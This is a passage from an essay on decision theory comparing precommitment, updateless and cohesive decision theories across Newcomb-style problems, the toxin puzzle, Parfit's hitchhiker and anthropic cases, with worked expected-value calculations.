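Arntzenius and colleagues can resist this argument. They hold that people face decisions one at a time, so no norms of rationality apply to whole sequences of choices. If they are right, Eve should take piece 101, even if a rule that stops her at piece 100 would leave her better off overall. Meacham's argument has force for anyone who thinks that a foreseeable disaster isn't excused just because each step towards it was an improvement. On both views, an agent should bind itself if it can, and they differ only on what it should do if it can't.

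### Two predictors and one commitment

How much a commitment covers depends on when the agent makes it and on which theory the agent follows. Suppose an agent can bind itself at noon. Two predictors, A and B, have each set up a transparent Newcomb problem for it, and all the boxes stay covered until 14:00. A scanned the agent at 11:00 and filled her boxes accordingly. B will scan it at 13:00 and then fill hers. Each predicts with 99% accuracy whether the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. A's scan also lets her foresee what the agent will do at noon.

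If the agent does nothing at noon, it will take both boxes from each predictor, whichever theory it follows, and can expect $11,000 from each. Under the best policy, which is to leave the $1,000 only if the second box is full, it can expect $990,010 from each.

- **A CDT agent** sees that binding itself to this policy against B will cause B to forecast one box, a gain of $979,010. A's boxes are already full or empty. If the agent's credence that A put the million in is q, binding itself against her would lose it $1,000q on average and gain it nothing. It therefore binds itself against B alone.
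- **An EDT agent** also treats its binding as evidence of what A foresaw at 11:00. It has not looked in her boxes, so binding itself would be good news about them, and it does so against both predictors.

| | Expected from A | Expected from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent binds at noon | $11,000 | $990,010 | $1,001,010 |
| EDT agent binds at noon | $990,010 | $990,010 | $1,980,020 |

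If someone had lifted the covers off A's boxes at 11:30, the EDT agent would have had no reason to bind itself against her either.

EDT agents can even use binding to protect themselves against true information. In a case of Arntzenius's that Meacham discusses, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose that bet. Whichever it hears, an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. It can therefore expect to lose $7 over the ten games. If it binds itself to bet on the Yankees before it hears anything, it can expect to gain $7. A CDT agent can expect the same gain without binding itself, because it ignores what the predictor tells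 it.

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code will write a successor that decision theorists on LessWrong call "Son of CDT". This successor one-boxes whenever the prediction depends causally on the rewritten code, but it still two-boxes if the prediction was made before the rewrite. At 14:00 in the example, a UDT agent would leave both predictors' $1,000. Son of CDT leaves B's but takes A's, although the two predictors are equally accurate and have offered it the same prizes.

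### Whether an intention can bind

Humans cannot rewrite their code, and most have no machine to hold them to a policy, but they do form intentions. If intentions were binding, anyone could commit herself at noon just by deciding to.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the best-known argument against this in 1983. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money reaches your account in the morning. You keep the money whether or not you then drink. You may not give yourself an outside incentive to drink, such as by hiring someone to punish you for backing out. Kavka thought that you could not win the money, because you know that by the afternoon you will have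 no reason to drink, and you cannot sincerely intend to do something that you expect to have no reason to do.

*Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* (Ferrero 2006) helps explain why the puzzle is so hard. A lecturer wants to make sure she spills some ink in class tomorrow. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk at the right moment. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, so that she will choose to spill it. Or she could simply decide to spill it, and do so tomorrow because it still seems worth doing. The pill binds her in Meacham's first sense. The threat leaves her a choice but changes what is at stake. The plain decision does neither, and Ferrero argues that it relies on her reasons staying the same from one day to the next. Kavka's rules exclude the pill and the threat, and the plain decision fails because the reason for intending to drink expires before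 it is time to drink. The same happens to the hitchhiker on reaching the city.

Even a sincere resolution may have no force. Ferrero recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has firmly resolved to give up gambling. Back at the table, he finds that his resolution is now only a memory and that "nothing prevents me from gambling". His resolution fails because he has noticed that anyone who can bind himself by one mental act can release himself by another, not because his will is weak.

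Three philosophers have nonetheless argued that earlier plans can carry weight:

- **Edward McClennen** defends *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then carries it out because it has adopted it, even where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. A resolute agent could intend to drink the toxin, and it would drink it.
- **David Gauthier** defends *constrained maximisation*, a disposition to cooperate with those one expects to cooperate in return, even when defecting would pay more.
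- **Michael Bratman** treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which people need in order to coordinate their activities and to avoid deliberating all over again at every step. Plans should therefore be stable, but not rigid. Bratman does not think that you should drink the toxin.

Whether Gauthier's disposition is advantageous depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose that the payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma and that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser who meets an ordinary maximiser wrongly cooperates with probability q. The expected payoff from a random encounter is then 1 + rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximiser and 1 + 2rq for an ordinary one. Constrained maximisers do better if p/q is greater than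 1 + 1/r. If they make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as ordinary maximisers fool them.

By 1994 Gauthier had added the condition that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker who pays meets this condition, since she would have died without the plan. So does the person who drinks the toxin and keeps the million. Someone who pays $100 after losing the toss in the counterfactual mugging does not, so Gauthier's view is narrower than UDT.

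All three theories would help Eve only if she had made a plan beforehand. Given such a plan, Meacham notes, they require her to stop taking pieces at some point, whereas his own rule only permits it. But once Eve has taken her hundredth piece, the present reference point is the moment when Satan offers the next one, and if she isn't bound by any earlier perspective, she isn't bound by the plan she made earlier.

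Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that readers make a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to earlier. Schmied thinks that this is good by definition and leads to the same actions as FDT. The commitment is meant to be a psychological attachment, a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and to leave academic theories of rational choice unchanged. On this view, people should cause their later selves to act irrationally. A LessWrong commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei, presumably Wei Dai, objected to conceding the word "rational" so early, since there might be a more elegant theory on which one should always do what is rational. Schmied agrees that the framing ultimately fails, but considers it useful for persuading sceptics.

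The claim that the commitment is good by definition relies on an ambiguity. It is trivially good to commit now to whatever it is good *now* to commit to, but it doesn't follow that it is good now to commit to whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. At noon, a CDT agent would have to throw away up to $1,000 on predictor A for the sake of a commitment it never made. One of Schmied's readers argued similarly that a commitment made today would ignore only what one learns afterwards, because a more sweeping commitment looks worse by one's current decision theory. Another, greeted as Eliezer and presumably Yudkowsky, replied that a CDT agent making the great commitment would become Son of CDT, which is not the same as FDT.

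Schmied answers that the difference hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough before they commit. That seems right for predictions based on detailed scans. But Neal's realistic predictors use only statistical patterns, and one of them could have made a forecast last year from a person's age and education. A CDT agent committing today has no reason to make the commitment cover that earlier forecast.

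It is also doubtful that the great commitment would hold. DiGiovanni, a critic of UDT, thinks that an agent should do what is best from its perspective at the time (time-slice rationality). He distinguishes intending to one-box from being bound to do so. He argues that an intention neither forces nor obliges the later self to act, just as declaring support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. Ordinary resolutions succeed because something at the time of action supports them. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym arrives with some momentum and a picture of how fit she will be, and someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience. But DiGiovanni struggles to imagine looking at two full boxes and feeling worse about taking both. He worries that people who rely on "fake" commitments give up money without getting the benefits of real ones.

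Schmied's replies lend some support to this. When a reader worried about locking in a mistake, Schmied answered that if the great commitment turned out to require something crazy, one could just decide that one had never meant it. A hitchhiker with that escape clause could use it at the cash machine to avoid paying, and a driver who was good enough at predicting people would know this. Another reader would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a commitment that his past self would have made, but would not burn to death for one.

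Still, a resolution need not be perfect to be useful. Arntzenius and colleagues grant that forming an intention can make a later act more likely, and they would call an agent irrational if it could do this and failed to when it mattered. Suppose that a hitchhiker's resolution to pay will hold with probability h, and that the driver is 99% accurate about whether it will. The driver takes her with probability 0.01 + 0.98h. Her expected loss is $990,000 if h is 0, $500,495 if it is 1/2 and $10,990 if it is 1, so each percentage point added to h reduces her expected loss by about $9,790. But if Eve has even a one in ten million chance of giving in at each piece, independently of the others, she is certain to take infinitely many.

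How far an intention binds therefore depends partly on psychology. A CDT or EDT agent already has reason to form an intention to the extent that it changes what the agent will do later. If the intention leaves the later choice open, the present reference point gives the later self no reason to honour it.

### Why noon and not an hour earlier

A CDT agent that had bound itself at 10:00 would have influenced both scans and could have expected another $979,010. It can seem arbitrary that what the agent does at 14:00 depends on when it happened to gain the power to bind itself. If it had gained that power at 13:01, it would have lost B's million as well.

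One reply is that an agent cannot bind itself in the past. Noon is when the agent acts, and any act comes too late to affect some things. Someone who buys fire insurance at noon isn't covered for a fire at 11:00, and nobody concludes that she should act as if she were. The complaint about timing gives the agent a reason to bind itself as soon as it can. In principle it loses nothing by committing early, because a policy can already specify how to respond to whatever the agent learns later. Real people cannot compare all the policies open to them, so they do have a reason to wait, as the reader who feared locking in a mistake recognized.

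The reply works less well for someone who never had the option to bind themselves. If having bound oneself is the only reason to leave the $1,000, then a hitchhiker who cannot bind herself has no reason to pay, and a driver who knows this will leave her in the desert. One reader of the LessWrong copy suggested that, for concrete problems, it is enough to *imagine* having made the commitment before first learning that one would face the problem. That would get the hitchhiker to the city. But an imagined commitment does not remove any options, so if she pays because of it, she is deciding from a perspective other than her present one.

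## The agent's actual past self as the reference point

To act on a commitment she only imagines having made, a hitchhiker needs to know what the person making it would have believed and wanted. That person could be the hitchhiker herself at some earlier time. Meacham based a rule on this idea in 2010, cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, whether or not it could have bound itself then.

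### Cohesive expected utility

The rule compares comprehensive strategies. The decision problems to which they assign acts include the agent's current credences and utilities as well as the acts open to it. If ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for its initial utilities, the cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The formula is the same as for committing from the present moment, but it uses the agent's initial credences and utilities instead of the current ones. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that strategy prescribes for the present problem. The evidential version is a form of updateless EDT, and the causal version is a form of updateless CDT.

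If the hitchhiker's first credences already described the driver correctly, she pays when she reaches the city, because paying is by far the better strategy according to those credences. As in UDT, she uses her knowledge that she is now safe only to determine which part of the strategy applies. Meacham makes this point in response to the impression that his theory ignores learning.

Like CDT and EDT, cohesive decision theory is a rule for choosing an act in the problem at hand. It does not require willpower, foresight, a plan or an earlier promise, so it applies to the hitchhiker even if she had never considered beforehand that she might get lost in a desert.

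Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares Meacham's rule with the two theories closest to it. On Gauthier's early theory, an agent should perform an act if it belonged to the best plan at some earlier time, but the theory does not specify which time. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore recommends taking one box if that time came before the prediction and two if it came after. McClennen's resolute chooser uses a definite time. She acts on how things looked when she recognised the best plan. But if nobody warned her about the predictor, she had recognised no plan in advance and will take both boxes. For the same reason, she will refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Meacham avoids both problems by fixing the time at the agent's beginning and requiring only that the agent *would* have made the commitment then.

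The causal version has its own problem with time. Suppose the predictor made her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017 and is almost never wrong. A one-boxing strategy can influence the forecast only if the agent adopts it before then. Greene calculates that the causal version recommends taking one box only if the initial credence in being located before noon that day is more than about 0.001. Greene thinks it may be impossible to specify such a credence for a self with no evidence. Specifying it is easier for an actual first self, which existed at a definite time and may have had some idea when that was. But if that self came into existence after the forecast and knew this, the causal version recommends taking both boxes.

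### When the agent cannot remember its first credences

Under the first formula, an agent may have to act on credences it has long forgotten. Meacham's second version avoids this by using only what the agent believes and values now:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

Each icᵢ is a credence function the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is the agent's present credence that it started with icᵢ. The inner sum is the strategy's expected utility, calculated with icᵢ and the agent's *present* utilities, u. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighted by cr(icᵢ). Meacham notes that this version has the standard form of a decision rule, because what it recommends depends only on the agent's current credences, its current utilities and the available acts.

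The counterfactual mugging shows how the averaging works. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so an earlier self could have had almost any credence in heads. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that its first credence in heads was 0.001 and 10% confident that it was 0.05. As before, paying is worth 10,100p − 100 if the credence in heads is p.

| First credence in heads | Present credence that this was it | Value of paying |
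|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | $405.00 |
| 0.001 | 90% | −$89.90 |

The average is −$40.41, so the agent refuses. Equivalently, its expected first credence in heads is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059, which is below the threshold of 1/101, or about 0.0099. It would have paid if it had been sure that it started at 0.05, or even just more than about 18% confident of this.

The calculation assumes that both possible first selves thought the game equally likely to happen. If the self with a credence of 0.05 in heads had thought it ten times as likely as the other did, its $405 would get ten times the weight in the average, and the agent would pay. So the result of the second version can depend on how likely an earlier self thought it was that she would meet a predictor, even though the agent has now met one.

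What the agent should do can also depend on evidence about its own past. Suppose the agent, still holding its $100, finds an old diary that convinces it that its first credence in heads was 0.05. The diary contains no information about the coin or the predictor. The agent is as certain as before that the coin landed tails, but now it should pay.

### Boxes the agent knew about from the beginning

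Read literally, "initial credences" are the first credences the agent ever had. Meacham describes a variant of the transparent Newcomb problem that tests this reading. In it, the agent's first credences already encode what is in both boxes.

He tells the story about an EDT agent that can bind itself. Such an agent would normally bind itself to taking one box before it looked, but this one never could, because it has known the contents for as long as it has had beliefs. If it has always been certain that the second box is empty, it has always expected one-boxers to get nothing and two-boxers to get $1,000, so it takes both boxes and ends up poor. An agent that follows cohesive decision theory on the literal reading does the same, since it judges strategies by those same initial credences.

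Meacham denies that the argument from wealth applies here. As he understands it, that argument works against a theory when its followers can foresee that choosing differently would make them richer, but still don't. This agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich, and it is right if its credences are accurate.

A critic could appeal to objective chances instead. If the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time, a dedicated one-boxer's expected winnings, calculated from those chances, are far higher. Meacham replies that if the agent does not know the chances, the argument merely relies on the agent's ignorance. If the agent does know them, its initial credences conflict with its beliefs about the chances, so it is no surprise that it does badly.

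The case also requires an agent that is nearly certain from the start that the second box is full whatever its strategy. Suppose it assigns this probability 1 − ε, and assigns probability ε to an ordinary transparent problem with a 99% accurate predictor. Compared with always taking both boxes, a strategy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million loses an expected $1,000(1 − ε) from the first possibility and gains an expected $979,010ε from the second. The agent therefore takes both boxes only if ε is below about 0.00102, so it must start out about 99.9% sure that its strategy makes no difference to the second box.

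The literal reading can treat people differently even when they know exactly the same things. *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, by Meacham, points out that on some popular accounts of evidence, a subject can have evidence from the moment she comes into existence. On David Lewis's account, a person's evidence consists of the possibilities that fit her present experience and memories. Imagine that a machine duplicates a woman just after she has seen a million dollars in the second box. The two women remember the same childhood and see the same boxes. The original's first credences date from infancy, and if they gave enough weight to the predictor's accuracy, she should leave the $1,000. The duplicate's first credences already take the sight of the million into account, so she should take both boxes.

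One could avoid this by counting the original's infancy as part of the duplicate's past too. But then the theory needs an account of which earlier selves belong to the same subject. Brian Hedden, whose work Meacham discusses, doubts that a satisfactory account exists. Meacham also mentions cases of fusion, in which one person succeeds two people with different credences. Such a person has two first selves, who may disagree about what to do.

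### Why the first credences and not the last?

Meacham admits that taking "initial credences" literally is uncomfortable, since choosing an agent's first credences over, say, its last ones seems arbitrary. He prefers to read the term as referring to an ur-prior, and mentions a third reading on which these credences belong to an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher observed that if an odd prior is still coherent, something beyond coherence must determine which prior an updateless agent should use. An agent's credences when it first formed them, at age thirty and this morning may all obey the laws of probability, but each set may lead to a different policy.

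Greene's article suggests a better defence of the starting point. Greene thinks we should evaluate decision theories as a scientist evaluates a treatment, by isolating their effects. The imagined experiment should begin when the agent can first adopt a decision theory, because a later start would leave out some of the effects. It should not begin earlier either, because if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory could not have influenced the forecast, and the experiment would instead test whatever produced the agent. On this view, the agent's beginning matters because that is when its way of choosing could first make a difference. The agent that gained the power to bind itself only at noon had reason to wish it had gained that power earlier, but it could not sensibly wish to have had it before its first self existed.

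This gives a reason to count everything the agent's policy could have influenced since the agent came into existence, but not to adopt the beliefs the agent had then. One could trace a policy's effects from infancy onwards and estimate them using an adult's understanding of physics and predictors. That approach would need a principle for deciding which later knowledge to use, since an agent that also used its knowledge of how the coin landed would refuse to pay. The literal reading needs no such principle because it excludes everything the agent learned after its first moment.

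### Foolish first credences

An agent's first opinions may also have been unreasonable. Suppose an agent began life certain that a coin was fair, yet had a credence of 0.001 that it would land heads. This violates Lewis's Principal Principle, which links a person's credence in an outcome to her beliefs about its chance. By those credences, paying in the counterfactual mugging has an expected value of −$89.90, so on the literal reading the agent must refuse, even after it has recognised its mistake. The second version gives the same answer if the agent remembers its first credences correctly, because it averages over what they might have been, not what they should have been.

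One advantage of judging strategies by the agent's first credences is that errors made later in life don't affect the standard. Meacham describes a similar advantage in responding to evidence. Someone who responds wrongly to one piece of evidence and then receives another carries the mistake forward if she updates her current credences, but corrects it if she goes back to a fixed starting point and takes account of all her evidence together. Fixing the standard early still preserves any error that was there at the start.

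A defender could replace the agent's first credences with the nearest reasonable ones. Meacham considers this move for theories of belief and finds it hard to formulate well. The rule needs a measure of closeness, because an arbitrary set of reasonable credences might have nothing in common with the agent's own. The rule also relies less on the agent's actual past self as it corrects more of those first credences.

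Another reply is that an agent cannot do better than trust its prior. An imagined interlocutor in *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a LessWrong post, claims that the prior is subjective and that, from its own perspective, it is the most accurate description of reality the agent can give. A reader answered that he was not sure priors are wholly subjective, and that working out what they should be is part of philosophy. Either way, the interlocutor's argument does not support using the agent's actual past self as the reference point, because an adult can describe the world far more accurately than she could when she formed her first opinions.

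### Values that have changed

The two versions of cohesive decision theory also differ over whose values count. In an example of Meacham's, an agent initially values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to value only money later. The best strategy by her initial values is to spend her whole life promoting happiness, so the first version requires her to keep doing so after she has stopped caring about it. If "initial" is taken literally, this version would also require a surgeon to judge her career by what mattered to her as a baby.

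A comprehensive strategy can respond to changes in values because each decision problem includes the agent's current utilities. If an agent's first self wanted its later selves to get whatever they came to want, it would choose a strategy that served their new values. But Meacham's agent cares only about happiness, so she would not choose such a strategy.

The second version uses present utilities, which lets the agent pursue what she now cares about. This has a drawback when predictors are involved. Suppose that at twenty she cares about hospitals, and a predictor will give them $1,000,000 immediately if it forecasts that she will give them $1,000 at forty. By then she cares only about her own money. By her values at forty, the strategy of giving is worth −$1,000, so under the second version she should refuse. An accurate predictor foresees this, and the hospitals get nothing. The first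 version would have secured the $1,000,000, but only by requiring her at forty to pay for something she no longer wants.

Meacham does not regard every such conflict as a defect. He calls a decision rule self-recommending, from a given perspective, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest from that perspective. He argues that we should not expect this of a rule when the agent thinks her utilities will change, because the conflict may only reflect the different goals her later self will pursue. This answers the objection to standard decision theory, but cohesive decision theory still needs a way to choose between the two sets of utilities. Schmied's phrase "cooperating with your past self" fits best when the two selves want the same things. When they don't, cooperating requires the later self to serve aims she rejects, and the case for doing so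 needs more than an appeal to her own interests.

### The alcoholic at the bar

Changing the credences or the utilities does not help with another of Meacham's cases. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will give in and drink if she goes. Under EDT she should stay at home, but under cohesive decision theory she should go to the bar.

For illustration, suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 2 units of utility, an evening at home 0, and an evening of drinking −20. If she thinks there is an 80% chance she would drink, going is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 20 = −15.6, so she should stay at home. But the cohesive formula evaluates each strategy as if she will follow it, so her 80% estimate has no effect on the result. "Go and don't drink" is worth 2, which makes it the best strategy, and its first step is to go.

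The theory's advice is to go out and not drink, and following all of it would give her the best evening available. But she believes that if she goes out, she will drink, which is worse than ignoring the advice entirely. Knowing that drinking would disobey the theory therefore doesn't help her decide whether to leave the house.

A more promising reply is that refusing a drink may not be an available act. If she is unable to refuse once she is at the bar, no strategy can prescribe refusing, and under the theory she should stay at home. This reply handles compulsion but not the case of someone who could refuse but probably won't, which seems the more natural way to understand the example. Meacham himself lists the advice to go to the bar among the counterintuitive consequences of his rules.

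An agent that can bind itself can reasonably value a course of action by where it leads, because binding guarantees that the agent gets there. Cohesive decision theory assigns the course the same value even when nothing guarantees that the agent will complete it. So although the theory doesn't require willpower, an agent that lacks it may do badly by following the theory's advice one step at a time. The hitchhiker faces the same risk if she is only moderately likely to do what the theory says, since a driver who predicts well will respond to what she would actually do in the city.

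### Situations the earlier self never considered

Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT informally in nearly the same terms as Meacham's theory. They say it recommends "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". They illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating what he really believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

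Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, Bob will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she is dealt a high card. Her expected loss before the deal is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents, so before the deal she would have wanted to commit to keeping every card hidden. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, because Alice, holding the low card, gives up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high one.

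For this purpose, Alice does not have to go back to her first credences. Any earlier self that understood the game and had not seen the card will do. Demski and Garrabrant's phrase leaves open which earlier self to use, while Meacham's literal reading requires the very first. The difference matters because Demski and Garrabrant hold that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the agent might face. A prior that already contains all the possibilities meets this condition, but a realistic agent keeps thinking of new ones, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all its decisions.

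An infant has never thought of a predictor who pays people according to what they would have done on tails. If its credences do not cover any world with such a predictor, the cohesive formula gives paying and refusing the same value, so it cannot guide the agent. A self from last year might have read about the problem and formed a view, but the literal reading excludes that self.

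## A prior without evidence as the reference point

An agent may have formed its first credences foolishly or forgotten them since, and it may have known what was in the predictor's boxes before it believed anything else. Meacham prefers a reading of cohesive decision theory that does not rely on them. It judges strategies by an ur-prior, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. If up stands for the ur-prior, a strategy CS is worth

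Σ up(w : CS) · u(w)

A lack of evidence does not determine what anyone should want, so the utilities have to come from somewhere else. Meacham's second formula uses the agent's present utilities, as do the examples below.

### A state of mind or a standard

Ur-priors come from the theory of belief. In his later paper on them, Meacham examines a rule called ur-prior conditionalization, under which a person's credences at any time should be

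cr(·) = up(· | E)

Here E is all the evidence she has at that time, and the dot stands for any proposition. An agent that uses the ur-prior as its reference point uses the same function both to set its credences, by conditioning on its evidence, and to judge its policies, without conditioning. Suppose its ur-prior in the counterfactual mugging gives heads a probability of 1/2. Once it has seen tails, its credence in heads is 0, and it would turn down any side bet on heads. It still pays the $100 because it judges its policy by the unconditional 1/2.

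The ur-prior may not describe a state the agent was ever in, because the agent may never have been without evidence. On Lewis's account of evidence, anyone who experiences anything already has some. Meacham also imagines a robot that already has a piece of evidence in its memory banks when someone first switches it on.

Alternatively, the ur-prior can represent the agent's *evidential standards*, roughly what it finds plausible apart from its evidence. Meacham suggests several things that could fix these standards, such as the agent's dispositions to form beliefs, or its opinions about what one should believe given various bodies of evidence. All of them belong to the agent's present state of mind. A doctor who sees a test result before she knows anything else about the patient can still ask how likely the disease was apart from that result. She doesn't have to remember a time before she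 saw it.

Meacham also considers a definition between these two, on which an ur-prior is any function that yields the agent's actual credences when conditioned on its evidence at each time. This definition is economical, but it doesn't fix the probability of evidence the agent has had all its life. If one function fits the agent's credences, so do infinitely many others, which can give that evidence any probability above 0. Suppose an agent has always known that the coin landed tails. An ur-prior with a credence of 1/2 in heads and one with a credence of 1/200 would fit its credences equally well, but the agent should pay according to the first and refuse according to the second. The definition therefore doesn't settle what the agent should do in the cases where first credences caused trouble.

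Evidential standards change the verdicts in those cases. The agent whose first credences encoded the contents of the boxes now takes one box, because its knowledge of the contents is evidence, which the ur-prior excludes. The woman whom a machine duplicated in front of the full box gets the same advice as her duplicate, since the two have the same state of mind and so the same standards, and nobody has to decide which earlier selves belong to whom.

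Foolish opinions also matter less if the ur-prior has to meet further norms, a version Meacham calls "normatively loaded". The agent that began life certain its coin was fair, yet with a credence of 0.001 in heads, would have to use 1/2 instead, so it would pay in the mugging. Meacham thinks loaded evidential standards are the most promising basis for a theory of belief, although the problem of finding the nearest reasonable credences remains.

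### One ur-prior or many

Objective Bayesians hold that all agents ought to have the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between agents. On the objective view, if two agents with the same values, evidence and options rate a policy differently, at least one of them has made a mistake. On this view, agents who plan together also avoid what Meacham calls the awkward task of choosing whose prior to use.

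On the subjective view, one agent may be right to pay in the counterfactual mugging while another with the same information is right to refuse. A single agent's evidential standards may also change. Meacham describes people who, without learning anything new, come to care more about one theoretical virtue, such as simplicity, and less about another, such as unification. If a hitchhiker's standards shifted like this between the desert and the city, the policy she thought best in the desert might no longer be best when the time came to pay. The objective view rules out such a shift as irrational, because it holds that there is only one set of standards to have.

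### One's own existence as evidence

An agent that sets aside all its evidence must also set aside the fact that it exists. *Your existence is informative*, a post on the subject, argues that this fact is evidence even though nobody ever observes her own absence. In its example, learning that *this* planet has life tells you more than learning that some planet does, because there could have been life elsewhere and none here. Someone who rejects this has to define "herself" as something that exists whatever happens, and then she no longer knows whether she is that thing.

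In most decisions, an agent can ignore the worlds that do not contain it. Its policy changes nothing there, so those worlds add the same amount to the value of every policy. But they can affect which policy is best when the agent's existence depends on what it would do.

Suppose a creator is considering whether to build a certain agent. She will build it only if she predicts that, once built, it will perform an unpleasant task. She predicts correctly 99% of the time and cannot enforce anything afterwards. The agent's life is worth 100 units of utility to it, the task would cost it 10, and it values a world without it at 0. By an ur-prior that describes this set-up correctly and leaves open whether the agent exists, the two policies are worth:

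- Perform the task: 0.99 × (100 − 10) + 0.01 × 0 = 89.1
- Refuse: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

An agent that is certain it exists compares 90 with 100 and refuses. Both CDT and EDT imply this refusal, as they do for the hitchhiker who has reached the city.

The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, with creation in place of rescue. But the hitchhiker wanted the driver to trust her while she was still in the desert, whereas the created agent was never in a position to want to be built. Its present self has no reason to perform the task, and its first self had none either, because it already existed. Of the perspectives considered so far, only the ur-prior gives a reason to perform it.

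It can also favour paying a very high price. Let V be the amount by which the agent prefers living without the task to never existing, and let c be the cost of the task. Performing it is the better policy when

0.99(V − c) > 0.01V

which holds for any c below about 99% of V. An agent whose life is worth 100 should therefore accept a cost of 98, which leaves it with a life barely worth living, for the sake of a creation that has already happened. Many people who would pay the driver will balk at this.

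The result also depends on V, a value that ordinary choices never require. For a selfish agent, V is how much better it is to live than never to have existed. An agent that cares only about the total happiness in the world may think that the creator would otherwise have built someone just as happy. Its V is then 0, and it should refuse the task however small the burden. So using the ur-prior keeps an agent from treating its existence as settled when it compares policies, but does not by itself imply that the agent should do the task in order to exist.

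Defenders of UDT can point to another kind of case, where updating on one's existence leads to stranger behaviour. Suppose that a flood long ago either destroyed or spared a distant city, and the ur-prior gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. The creator knows what happened. If the city survived, she builds the agent only if she predicts that it will press a button that lowers its payoff by 1 unit. If the city was destroyed, she builds the agent only if she predicts that it won't press the button. Her predictions are again right 99% of the time. The agent values the city's survival at 1,000 units and, for simplicity, doesn't care whether it exists itself.

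An EDT agent that takes its existence as given reasons that if it presses, the city almost certainly survived. Pressing is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989 and not pressing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so it presses. Yet its choice has no influence on the flood. Under the ur-prior, the city has an even chance of surviving and the agent has an even chance of existing, whichever policy it follows. Pressing lowers expected value by half a unit, so an agent that judges policies by the ur-prior does not press.

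A CDT agent would leave it alone even after updating, because CDT treats the city's fate as fixed. The problem therefore comes from combining EDT with updating on one's existence. DiGiovanni discusses this kind of behaviour in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) and finds it counterintuitive, but no worse in principle than what EDT recommends in familiar cases such as the smoking lesion. The flood gives someone who already accepts EDT's advice in those cases little further reason to object.

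### Learning from the fact that one exists

DiGiovanni's article defends agents that follow EDT and also update on their own existence and situation. Philosophers call this *anthropic* reasoning and disagree about how to do it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person, in a red jacket. If it lands tails, she creates ten people in separate rooms, two in red jackets and eight in blue. You find that your jacket is red. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

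| Rule | Credence in heads |
|---|---|
| Only rule out worlds in which nobody wears red | 1/2 |
| Favour worlds where a larger *share* of people wear red | 5/6 |
| Favour worlds where a larger *number* of people wear red | 1/3 |

Under the last rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent weights each possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have exactly the agent's evidence. Tails puts two people in the agent's position and heads only one, so tails becomes twice as likely as heads. The rule about shares is a version of the *self-sampling assumption*.

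DiGiovanni derives each of these rules from an assumption about how likely you were to exist in each world. He splits the probability of finding yourself in red into the chance that you exist at all and the chance that, if you do, you are one of the people in red. If you were equally likely to be any of the people in a world, the second chance is 1 for heads and 2/10 for tails. If you were certain to exist either way, only these figures matter, and the probability of heads is 5/6. If your chance of existing is proportional to the number of people, the figure for tails is multiplied by ten, to 2, and the probability of heads is 1/3.

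He regards both answers as defensible. The case for moving away from 1/2 depends largely on the assumption that you could equally well have been anyone, which he calls only a plausible alternative to the view that you could not have been anyone else. On the latter view, the credence stays at 1/2.

None of this helps the creator's agent justify performing the task. All three rules assign probability 0 to worlds in which nobody has the agent's evidence, so under any of them the agent is certain that the creator built it. DiGiovanni notes that if an agent follows updateless EDT, it doesn't matter which of these rules shapes its beliefs.

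### A perspective that nobody occupied

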